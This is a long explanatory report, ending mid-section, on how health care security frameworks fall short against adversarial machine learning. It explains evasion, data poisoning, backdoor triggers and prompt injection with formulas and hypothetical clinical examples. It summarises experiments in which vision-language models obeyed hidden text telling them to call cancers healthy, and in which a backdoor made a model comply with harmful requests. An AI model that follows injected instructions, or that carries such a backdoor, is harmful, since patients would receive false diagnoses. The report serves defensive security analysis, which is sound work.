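# Extending health care security frameworks to adversarial attacks and data poisoning

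## Health care security frameworks and the attacks they were not written for

A security framework is a structured set of security outcomes or controls that an organisation uses to manage its security, or an auditor uses to check it. A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard, such as disk encryption or yearly training. Hospitals, insurers and medical device makers often work under several frameworks at once. The older frameworks were written when the things to protect were patient records, the networks that carry them and the software that handles them.

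Machine learning requires health care organizations to protect the behaviour of trained models as well. A model that flags pneumonia on chest radiographs, or drafts a clinic note from a recorded conversation, learned its behaviour from examples, and its output depends on its input. Anyone who can influence the examples or the input can change the output, possibly without stealing a password. Such attacks are usually called adversarial machine learning, which a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. The taxonomy leaves out attacks on the underlying platforms, which traditional cybersecurity taxonomies cover. Health care's security frameworks were developed mainly to address those platform attacks.

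### Four frameworks and how they differ

Information security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is responsible for one health care security framework, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), and its *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule* defines all three terms. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people and processes cannot access the data. Availability means that an authorised person can access and use the data on demand. Integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed the data "in an unauthorized manner", a definition that covers who changed the data and with what permission but does not require the data to be true.

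The HIPAA Security Rule, which HHS published in 2003, legally binds health plans, clearinghouses, most providers and their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. It protects electronic protected health information (PHI), but not PHI on paper or in speech. Every organisation must meet the rule's standards, but the rule does not prescribe specific products or measures. The organisation analyses its risks, then picks safeguards that are reasonable for its size, infrastructure and budget, and for the likelihood and seriousness of harm. Some specifications are "addressable", meaning an organisation may adopt an alternative with the same purpose if it documents why the original does not suit it. This flexibility lets the rule cover technology that was not foreseen in 2003, but it also leaves a hospital to work out for itself that a training set might need protecting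 from false content.

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, issued in February 2024 (NIST, 2024), is voluntary unless a government or a contract makes it binding. It lists outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. One outcome, PR.AA-05, is that access permissions follow least privilege (people get only the access their work needs) and separation of duties. Each organisation decides how to achieve the outcomes. It writes one profile of its current state and another of its target state, then works to close the gap. NIST states that the outcomes also apply to AI systems.

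HITRUST CSF is a set of controls that an organisation can certify against. HITRUST is the US body that owns it, accredits the assessors and issues the certificates. It offers three levels of assessment: a certificate from the two lighter ones, e1 and i1, lasts one year, and one from the most demanding, r2, lasts two. A hospital that buys software can ask the vendor for the certificate instead of inspecting the vendor itself. (The letters CSF occur in both names. Below, "CSF 2.0" always means NIST's framework.)

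ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems. An organisation defines a scope, assesses its risks and chooses controls. It then records in a "statement of applicability" which of the standard's reference controls it uses and why it leaves out the others. A certification body audits the system. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has a working process for finding and treating risks, but it is weaker evidence about the strength of any one safeguard.

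These differences determine how protections for AI could be added to each framework. Changing the HIPAA rule requires formal rulemaking. NIST can publish a supplementary profile, and HITRUST can write new requirements and have assessors test them. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a hospital could add data poisoning to its own risk register immediately, without outside approval.

### The attacks

Most terms in the table follow the glossary in NIST's taxonomy. An exception is "model inversion", which is HITRUST's name for the threat; NIST's nearest term is "data reconstruction". The medical examples are hypothetical.

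| Attack | What the attacker does | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gives a wrong output; the altered input is an adversarial example | Faint changes to the pixels of a skin photograph make a classifier label a melanoma as benign. |
| Data poisoning | Inserts or alters training, fine-tuning or feedback data so that the resulting model misbehaves | A technician relabels pneumonia films as normal before the hospital retrains its chest X-ray model. |
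| Backdoor | Poisons a model so that it misbehaves only when an input contains a chosen trigger | A model reads CT scans correctly, except that it reports no tumour whenever a small bright square sits in the corner. |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in text or images that a language model reads and then follows | White lettering on a white referral letter tells a summarising model to omit the penicillin allergy. |
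| Model extraction | Queries a model to learn its architecture or parameters, or enough to build a copy | A competitor sends thousands of heart tracings to a paid diagnostic service and trains its own model on the answers. |
| Model inversion | Uses a model's outputs to reconstruct features of its training data | Someone with access to a model that recognises genetic syndromes from faces recovers the likeness of a child in the training set. |

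Evasion happens after training, while poisoning happens before or during it. A backdoor needs both, because the attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later get it into a live input. Poisoning also varies with what the attacker controls. Someone who controls the labels can flip them. In many hospitals, a radiologist supplies the diagnosis and a technician handles only the image, so a technician who wanted to poison the data would have to use a "clean-label" attack, which alters samples but leaves their labels correct. In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model by exchanging model updates without sharing their patient data. A dishonest participant can tamper with the updates directly, which NIST calls model poisoning.

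Evasion has an exact definition. Write an input, say a radiograph, as a list of pixel values $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the label the model assigns to it. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) \ne f(x).$$

The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\varepsilon$ limits the change to any single pixel. With $\ell_2$ it limits the Euclidean length of the change, and with $\ell_0$ the number of pixels that change. In a targeted attack the second condition becomes $f(x+\delta)=t$, where $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The bound is a proxy for "a clinician would see the same image", so choosing $\varepsilon$ requires a judgement about human perception, which the formula does not provide.

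An attacker who knows the model's parameters (a "white-box" attacker) can compute which way to push each pixel. The simplest attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, sets $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, where $L$ is the model's error on the correct label. This moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error. A model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $w \cdot x$, shows why such small steps suffice. Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ with the sign of its weight shifts the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with $\varepsilon$ at one grey level out of 255, the shift is about 197 times the average absolute weight, though no pixel has visibly changed. Over small steps, deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the method to work.

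A "black-box" attacker sees only the model's answers and must find the decision boundary by trial and error. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. The attacker can also train a substitute model, build an adversarial example against it, and count on that example to transfer to the real target.

The formula suits images and signals but fits clinical notes badly, because a word cannot be changed by a small numerical amount. The attacker has to preserve the text's meaning instead. Real attackers may also not use this mathematics. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

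### One false record and four controls

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack that shows the gap in conventional controls. An attacker recruits people to book ordinary appointments and recite scripted histories. In one such visit, a man describes unusual cardiac symptoms, says it is probably just stress, and mentions that it started after he changed his diet. An AI scribe, software that turns the conversation into a note, transcribes him accurately, and the physician reads and signs the note. The history is invented, but the visit is otherwise in order.

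Access control governs who may open the chart and write in it. The HIPAA rule requires the organisation to restrict electronic PHI to authorised persons and verify their identity. The physician is authorised, has logged in properly and is treating the patient in front of her, so these requirements do not help. Least privilege does not help either, because her job requires her to write notes. The patient may even have shown a genuine identity card.

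Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the note on the disk or on the network, but it does not detect false statements in the note. The Security Rule also calls for electronic measures to confirm that nobody has improperly altered the data. A common one is a checksum, a short value that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. A note that contained a false sentence when it was signed will still have the same checksum when it is exported to a training set, so it meets HHS's definition of integrity.

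The audit log shows which physician created the note, when, and from which workstation, and the entry looks like dozens of others that day. Any sign of an attack would appear across charts, as unrelated patients telling the same story in similar phrases over many months. Looking for that pattern means analysing many identifiable patients' records together. Abtahi and colleagues note that HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation both permit such analysis under conditions, but that most institutions avoid doing it on a large scale for fear of breaking the rules. An investigator who already suspects a record can still use the log to trace who entered it.

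Malware scanning searches files for known malicious code or monitors programs for suspicious behaviour. It supports the CSF 2.0 outcome that nobody can install or run unauthorised software. The note is a few paragraphs of prose and contains no code for a scan to find.

Months later a retraining job, running under an account with permission to read charts, copies the note into the training data. Every control has worked as designed. A single record will hardly change a model, and Abtahi and colleagues imagine 200 to 500 recruits over 12 to 18 months, though they rate their confidence in this scenario as low and know of no precedent. They treat as the main threat insiders with routine access who contribute data as part of their jobs, such as radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts. These insiders need no access to the model's code or to the machines that train it. A technician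 who mislabels films under her own account gets past the same four controls for the same reasons.

The existing frameworks are arguably worded broadly enough to cover data poisoning. The HIPAA rule requires protection against reasonably anticipated threats to integrity, and CSF 2.0 includes monitoring of software and data for adverse events, so a hospital that includes poisoning in its risk analysis is following both. But neither document specifically calls for this or describes adequate protection for a training set. HITRUST acknowledges that AI brings threats "not comprehensively addressed by current risk frameworks", and it counted its own CSF among those frameworks until it added AI requirements. HITRUST sells an AI certification, so it has a reason to find a gap, but its admission about its own product gives the claim some credibility.

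In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) observe that AI vulnerabilities tend to be more contextual, dynamic and opaque than those of other computer systems, and harder to identify and verify. Some are inherent in the model or its training data, which makes them difficult to mitigate even once found. Hospitals routinely handle software flaws by learning of them and installing patches, but that routine has no obvious counterpart for these vulnerabilities.

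### What conventional controls do stop

The old controls are still useful for AI, because a model is a file on a server, its training data sit in storage, and its answers travel over a network. HITRUST says that AI systems are still IT systems and need conventional security controls.

An outsider who wants to poison a chest X-ray model by editing images in the hospital's archive must first get past authentication and network protection. If he does alter stored files, comparing checksums can expose the change. He would face the same defences if he tried to replace the model itself with a doctored version. NIST's framework also includes the outcome that an organisation assesses the authenticity and integrity of suppliers' software before acquiring and using it. A digital signature on a model file can show that the file is the one the vendor released, but not that the vendor's training data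 were clean.

Some model file formats can carry executable code that runs when a program loads the file, and malware scanning may catch that code. Scanning is unlikely to catch a backdoor introduced through poisoned data, because the backdoor consists of slight changes to some of the model's millions of numbers.

Encryption at rest, tight permissions and monitoring of large transfers are the conventional defenses against theft of model files. Preventing theft protects the vendor's investment and also denies attackers white-box access, which would let them compute adversarial perturbations directly. An attacker without the file has to query the model through its ordinary interface, where a limit on the number of queries slows both evasion and extraction.

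A hospital that keeps backups of its model and data can restore an earlier version, provided it can tell which version predates the poisoning. Separation of duties reduces the number of people who can add training data without a second person reviewing it. Together, these measures push attackers towards the routes the hospital must keep open to function: the data that staff and patients legitimately contribute and the inputs that users legitimately submit.

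### Drift, disparity or attack

If poisoned data have come in by one of those routes, someone still has to notice that the model has gone wrong and recognise why. Models often go wrong without an attack. Drift, for example, is a change in a model's performance that occurs because data or practice changed, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a clinic starts to see older patients.

According to NIST, crude poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard metrics. Targeted poisoning and backdoors affect only a small set of cases, so they barely change the averages. Suppose a model normally detects 90 per cent of cancers and is used on 200 patients with cancer in a year. If four of those patients carry a backdoor trigger and the model misses all four, its expected sensitivity falls to 88.2 per cent. Chance alone moves the measured figure by about two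 percentage points in a typical year, so a quality committee reviewing the annual figure would see nothing unusual.

The committee could break the figures down by patient group, but an attacker can plan for that too. Abtahi and colleagues open with a hypothetical radiology model that begins to miss early lung cancers disproportionately in particular demographic groups. The errors resemble known health care disparities. A model can also develop this pattern without an attack, if the clinicians who labelled its training data underdiagnosed the group or if the data included few patients from it. Reviewers who find the gap therefore have a ready explanation and may well stop investigating.

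Hospitals that attribute a gap between patient groups to bias or drift would probably be right in most cases. The scenarios of Abtahi and colleagues are threat models, not documented incidents, and their estimates of how long detection would take rest on expert judgement. A hospital that treated every gap as sabotage would spend its security budget on ordinary bias. But while patients whose cancers are missed suffer the same harm whatever the cause, the remedies differ. Bias in the labels calls for better labels, and drift calls for retraining on recent data. If the cause is poisoning, retraining on recent data may bring in more poisoned data. NIST describes this problem in industrial control systems, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from live operation to keep up with drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during that period, and the retrained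 detector then lets the real attack through. A hospital that retrains on its own new records gives the people who contribute those records a similar opportunity.

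## What experiments on medical AI have shown

Researchers have made medical AI fail through evasion, poisoning and prompt injection, but they assumed very different kinds of access. Some experiments gave the attacker a copy of the model, while others only let the attacker publish web pages or add a line of text to a scan. To judge its own exposure, a hospital needs to know which kind of access an attacker could get, as well as how often the attack worked.

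### Evasion of imaging models

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three image classifiers modelled on well-known systems of the time: one for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in magnified photographs of skin. For each, they took ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical images.

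Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the Fast Gradient Sign Method over several steps:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The operation $\Pi$ keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Finlayson and colleagues took 20 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, which is about five grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They judged the changes imperceptible to people.

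For the black-box tests, the team used a separately trained substitute with the same architecture as the target. It also tested adversarial patches, which are visible images that the attacker pastes over part of the picture. The team optimised each patch across many images, positions and rotations so that it would work on any image. As a control, the team pasted in real medical images that the model had classified with high confidence.

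| Accuracy on | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Control patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Under white-box PGD attacks, the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100 per cent, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a doctor would not have caught these errors. The control patches reduced accuracy much less than the adversarial ones, so covering part of the image does not explain the failures. The black-box results may overstate how well such attacks would work in practice, because the attacker knew the model's architecture. Finlayson and colleagues consider that knowledge realistic, because most successful medical imaging models of the time were built from the same few pretrained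 networks.

They also suggest fraud as a motive. Suppose an insurer pays for skin surgery only if its own classifier confirms a melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma, but skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays are distinctive enough for the insurer to notice a mismatch or a repeat. Adding an adversarial perturbation to the patient's own photograph avoids this problem because it leaves the identifying features intact. If the dermatologist perturbs only borderline cases, a human reviewer will struggle to say that the classifier got them wrong. An insurer could also perturb mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for eye surgery.

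More recent models have the same weakness. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites measurements in which perturbations with $\varepsilon = 0.004$, about one grey level on the same scale, cut classification accuracy to 25.6 per cent for CT, 23.9 per cent for mammography and 6.4 per cent for MRI. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, on eight kinds of medical image. Models with ordinary medical fine-tuning did well on unaltered images but scored about 25 to 26 per cent under PGD. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples raised that score considerably.

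PGD can leave fine-grained noise that no scanner would produce, so an X-ray with only small pixel changes may still not look like a real radiograph. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, therefore used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to redraw the whole X-ray. The generator works from the original image and a short text prompt containing one adjustable placeholder word. The attack adjusts only the prompt's encoding and leaves the generator and the classifier unchanged. It is a white-box attack because it uses the classifier's gradients to find an encoding that makes the classifier fail.

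Pal and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Their attack lowered the AUROC to between 0.39 and 0.56 for classifiers that test for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and to between 0.44 and 0.49 for classifiers that test for many diseases at once. When clinicians read the images, their interpretation stayed the same for 95.9 per cent of the atelectasis images, which is good evidence that the disease had not changed and the model was wrong.

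For the multi-disease images the figure was only 73.8 per cent. In the remaining quarter, the attack may have altered the visible signs of disease, in which case a change in the classifier's answer would not show that it had been fooled. Pal and colleagues also found that their method reduced classifier performance more than PGD and two other pixel-based attacks. That ranking probably depends on how much they allowed the pixel attacks to change each image, since the white-box PGD attack of Finlayson and colleagues had reduced AUROC to zero on their own models.

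All of these attacks except the patch require someone to edit the digital image before the model reads it. An outsider would have to break into the system to do this, but the dermatologist in the fraud example would not, because he takes and submits the photograph himself. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a patch stuck to the lens of a retinal camera, where it would alter the image before any computer could record a checksum of the original.

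### Medical misinformation in training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied an attacker with much less access, who never touches the developer's computers. He publishes false articles online and waits for the software that gathers training text to collect them. They simulated this attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. NYU Langone, the New York health system where Alber's colleague Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia, which an attacker could hide in a web page's invisible code.

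According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the team chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5 per cent of its documents. The team had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles and used them to replace 0.5 or 1 per cent of the relevant material in one field. Models trained on the altered collections gave more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful answers on medical subjects the team had not targeted.

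The team then reduced the share of misinformation in the training data. According to Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. This took 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. TechSpot uses a different measure, reporting that more than 7 per cent of the model's answers contained incorrect information at the same share of 0.001 per cent. This figure is harder to interpret because a model trained on clean data also gives some wrong answers.

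An increase of 4.8 per cent is a modest effect from a tiny and very cheap dose, and it does not justify Tangermann's description of a model that "falls apart". The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, which is more worrying for a hospital that buys such a model because a good score is no evidence of clean training data. The researchers tried to repair the poisoned models with careful prompting and further instruction training, but neither worked.

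An attacker who can access the model file can plant false facts without any training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports an attack that did this by changing 1.1 per cent of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements, and the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. This attack is file tampering rather than data poisoning, and conventional controls can hinder it.

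### Screening answers with a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues could not repair the poisoned models, so they checked the models' answers instead. Their screen uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The software picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks whether the graph supports the relationship stated between them. NYU Langone says the screen works with any language model, in close to real time and on consumer-grade hardware.

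The screen caught 91.9 per cent of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. F1 combines recall $r$, the share of harmful content that the screen catches, with precision $p$, the share of its flags that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

An $F_1$ score of 0.857 and a recall of 0.919 imply a precision of about 0.80, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. Precision depends on how much of the tested material is harmful. If harmful statements are rarer in everyday use than in the test, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms, and clinicians may start to ignore the flags.

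The method can catch errors whatever their cause, including misinformation already on the web that nobody planted. But the graph contains only general medical knowledge and nothing about individual patients. If a summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy, every statement in it may still agree with the graph.

### Count against share

Alber and colleagues measured their dose as a share of the training data, so on that basis a larger training set costs more to poison. TechSpot quotes their estimate that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than US$100. In this estimate, the number of articles and the amount of training data both increase twentyfold. The team did not carry out this attack.

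Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found, however, that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the model and its training set grow. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document was a snippet of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team also varied the amount of clean data for the two smallest models and repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

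They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so the share fell more than twentyfold while the attack worked about equally well.

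Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In one, a model called Pythia learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The team got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The fine-tuning results may be the most relevant to health care, because a hospital is far more likely to fine-tune a purchased model on its own notes than to train one from scratch.

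Suppose 250 poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor in an imaging model, whatever the size of the training set. The table shows what share of each of three training sets they would make up, and the chance that a random check of 1,000 images would include at least one.

| Training images | Share that is poisoned | Poisoned images expected in the check | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
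| 10,000 | 2.5% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.25 | 22% |

If the attack needed a fixed share of 2.5 per cent, the million-image set would require 25,000 poisoned images, too many for one technician to slip in unnoticed. If 250 images were enough whatever the size of the set, she could contribute them in a year at about five a week. A larger training set would not dilute the attack, and it would make spot checks less useful. The percentages in the last column are optimistic, since a reviewer who draws a poisoned image must also recognise it.

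Abtahi and colleagues use 250 images out of a million in their opening scenario, and they assume that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to attack health care AI regardless of the size of the data set. The evidence for this assumption is weak. Souly and colleagues found that the number of samples needed stayed roughly constant in text models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they tested no image classifiers or medical models. Their three backdoors all had simple effects (gibberish, a change of language, compliance with a harmful request), and they say that more complex behaviour might need more data. They also did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the realistic safety training that developers do before release. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

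Neither team tested another reason for doubt. An invented trigger phrase does not occur in the clean data, so the model learns no other response to it there. Clean data does contain true claims about vaccines, which counteract false ones, and a larger collection of text contains more true claims. The success of a backdoor may therefore depend on the number of poisoned samples, while their share of the data still matters for misinformation. The opening scenario of Abtahi and colleagues looks more like the misinformation case. Their model misses lung cancers in certain demographic groups, and a million-image training set would probably contain many correctly labelled cancers from those groups. An attacker might need far more than 250 images to outweigh them. A small square in the corner of the scan, which appears in no clean image, is closer to what Souly and colleagues tested.

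### Prompt injection in scans and surgical video

Prompt injection does not require access to the model or its training data. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues ran 594 attacks on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025). They used 18 images of confirmed cancers: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and stained tissue. The model received a user's request to describe the image and a hidden instruction to name the organ but state that it looked healthy.

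Clusmann and colleagues put the hidden instruction in the text of the prompt, in the image itself, or in an image just before it. Without an injection, the share of cancers missed ranged from 17 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 41 per cent for Reka Core. With one, those two models missed 57 and 92 per cent. GPT-4o's miss rate rose the most, from 22 to 89 per cent. The reported attack success rates of 33 to 67 per cent are roughly the increases in these miss rates, not the share of attacks after which the model missed a cancer.

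GPT-4o and Reka Core followed faint or tiny text, which is harder for people to see, about as readily as large, clear text. The two Claude models missed fewer cancers when the text was faint. The team tested three defences, which were instructions to behave ethically, a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer, and both together. None of these worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instructions reduced the success rate of injections from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent.

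The study used only 18 images. All of them showed a cancer, so the study could not measure how easily an injection makes a model report disease in a healthy patient. The models also identified the organ correctly in only 59 to 80 per cent of cases, so a hospital would have been unwise to rely on them even without an attack.

A follow-up study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), fills some of these gaps. It used 100 video clips and eight tasks, such as spotting a surgical sponge, a polyp or bleeding. The researchers put false statements either in the prompt or on the screen. The table shows accuracy averaged over all tasks.

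| Model | No attack | False text in the prompt | False text on screen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Brief injections at the start or end of a clip did less harm, though they still lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 65 per cent to 44 and 39 per cent. The team also tested false alarms on ten clips without bleeding. On-screen text reporting bleeding lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70 to 3 per cent. Text disguised as device information on a surgical display misled o4-mini-high as much as an undisguised message did, but had less effect on the other three models.

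With false text on the screen, asking the models to reason step by step raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on real bleeding from 42 to 67 per cent but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50 to 37 per cent. The errors appeared in the intermediate steps, such as judgements of how fast blood was flowing, so a surgeon who read the reasoning would have found a consistent but false account of the video.

Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted the attacks better than its predecessor and sometimes warned that the writing on the screen did not match the picture, but it still lost more than a third of its accuracy under a full-length attack. The weakness that Clusmann and colleagues found therefore persisted in the next generation of models. It is uncertain whether the leading models of October 2026 share it, because Zhang and colleagues tested none of them. Their study is also not fully independent confirmation, since Clusmann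 and his colleague Jakob Kather are among its authors.

The two studies also assume different routes of attack. To put text on a live surgical video, an attacker would probably have to compromise the link between the endoscopy equipment and the model, which encryption and authentication make harder. Clusmann and colleagues describe an easier route. Hospitals routinely accept scans from outside radiologists, sometimes on an unprotected disc, and someone could add hidden text to the scans before the disc arrives. A malicious browser extension on a clinician's computer could also add hidden text when the clinician pastes a question into a web page.

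### The record of real attacks

These experiments do not show that anyone has carried out a poisoning or evasion attack on a clinical model in use. Finlayson and colleagues attacked classifiers they had built themselves, Alber and colleagues altered their own copies of a public data set, and Clusmann and colleagues ran all their injections in simulation. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a poisoned commercial model spreads to dozens of hospitals. They base it partly on the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers corrupted a conventional software vendor's updates.

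The experiments show that the attacks are possible under the stated conditions, but they cannot be used to estimate how often anyone attempts them. They also cannot rule out past attacks, because a hospital may have mistaken an attack for drift or bias.

Upcoding, in which a health care provider picks the billing codes that bring the highest payment, may be the closest thing to evasion in practice. Some providers look for subtle combinations of codes that influence reimbursement, and Finlayson and colleagues argue that this already amounts to an adversarial attack on the algorithms that decide payment. The provider doesn't need to compute gradients or break into a system, and each code may be truthful on its own.

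## Technical protections and what each can guarantee

A hospital or developer can intervene when a record enters the training data, during training, when the model processes a new input, and after something has gone wrong. A few protections have a mathematical proof that holds against every attacker of a stated kind, but most have only been shown to work in tests. Defences tested only against fixed attacks tend to look stronger than they are, because a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack.

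### Provenance records, hashes and signatures

A provenance record states where data came from, who contributed it and what anyone has done to it since. Hashes and digital signatures make the record hard to falsify. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that finding a second file with the same value is infeasible. A hash alone does not protect against someone who can change both the file and the stored hash. A digital signature does, because the signer computes it from the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

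A digital signature proves that the data or the model's weights have not changed since signing, but not that the data were true to begin with. It protects only against attackers who act after signing and do not have the key, so it does not stop scripted patient histories or mislabelled films entered before signing.

Signing needs little computing power. The administrative work is a larger burden, since someone has to protect the keys and sign a new version whenever a radiologist legitimately corrects a label. Abtahi and colleagues make provenance tracking their primary defence against poisoned models from vendors, but they base this on published research and report no hospital trial. The cryptography is well established, but it is less certain that hospitals would keep complete records, including each contributor's name, which they would need if they later had to remove one person's data.

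### Filtering outliers

A filter tries to find poisoned samples before or during training by looking for samples that differ from the rest. One method, spectral signatures, uses the model's own internal representation of each sample, a list of numbers $r_i$ taken from a late layer of the network. Within each class, the software finds the direction $v$ along which these representations vary most and gives every sample the score

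$$s_i = \big(v \cdot (r_i - \bar r)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the class average. Samples that share a backdoor trigger often lie far out along $v$, because the model has learned to represent the trigger strongly. The developer removes the highest scores and retrains.

The method assumes that poisoned samples form a distinct group. An attacker who knows about the filter can make poisoned samples resemble clean ones, and the scripted patient visits already resemble clean ones. Filtering also discards good data. If a hospital removes the most unusual 1 per cent of 100,000 images to catch 250 poisoned ones, at least 750 of the 1,000 discarded images are clean, and some of those probably show rare diseases.

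Abtahi and colleagues pair spectral signatures with input validation as the primary defence for their radiology scenario, again without testing them. Research outside medicine gives reason for caution. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that data-cleaning methods often rely on heuristics, and that such defences have failed against attackers who adapt to them.

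### Robust aggregation in federated learning

In federated learning, a central server usually averages the model updates that hospitals send. One dishonest participant can shift that average by any amount. If four hospitals send 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 as the change to one parameter, and a fifth sends −5, the mean is about −0.92 but the median is 0.10. Byzantine-robust aggregation methods limit the influence of extreme updates, for example by taking the median of each parameter. "Byzantine" is the computing term for participants who may send anything.

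The median works only if dishonest participants are a minority, and even then it only limits their influence. In the example, the fifth hospital could move the median anywhere between 0.10 and 0.11 by choosing its value, and small shifts in the same direction may add up over hundreds of training rounds. A hospital whose technician has poisoned its data will also send a poisoned update while believing it to be honest.

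The main drawback of using the median is that it underweights unusual hospitals. A children's hospital among general hospitals will send updates that look extreme for good reasons, and the median will barely reflect them. Using the median can also conflict with privacy, because some federated systems encrypt the updates so that the server sees only their sum, and it cannot compute a median from a sum. Abtahi and colleagues call robust aggregation the primary defence for federated learning, but their evidence comes from earlier general research, not from a network of hospitals under attack.

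### Adversarial training

Adversarial training protects against evasion by training the model on perturbed inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated its objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

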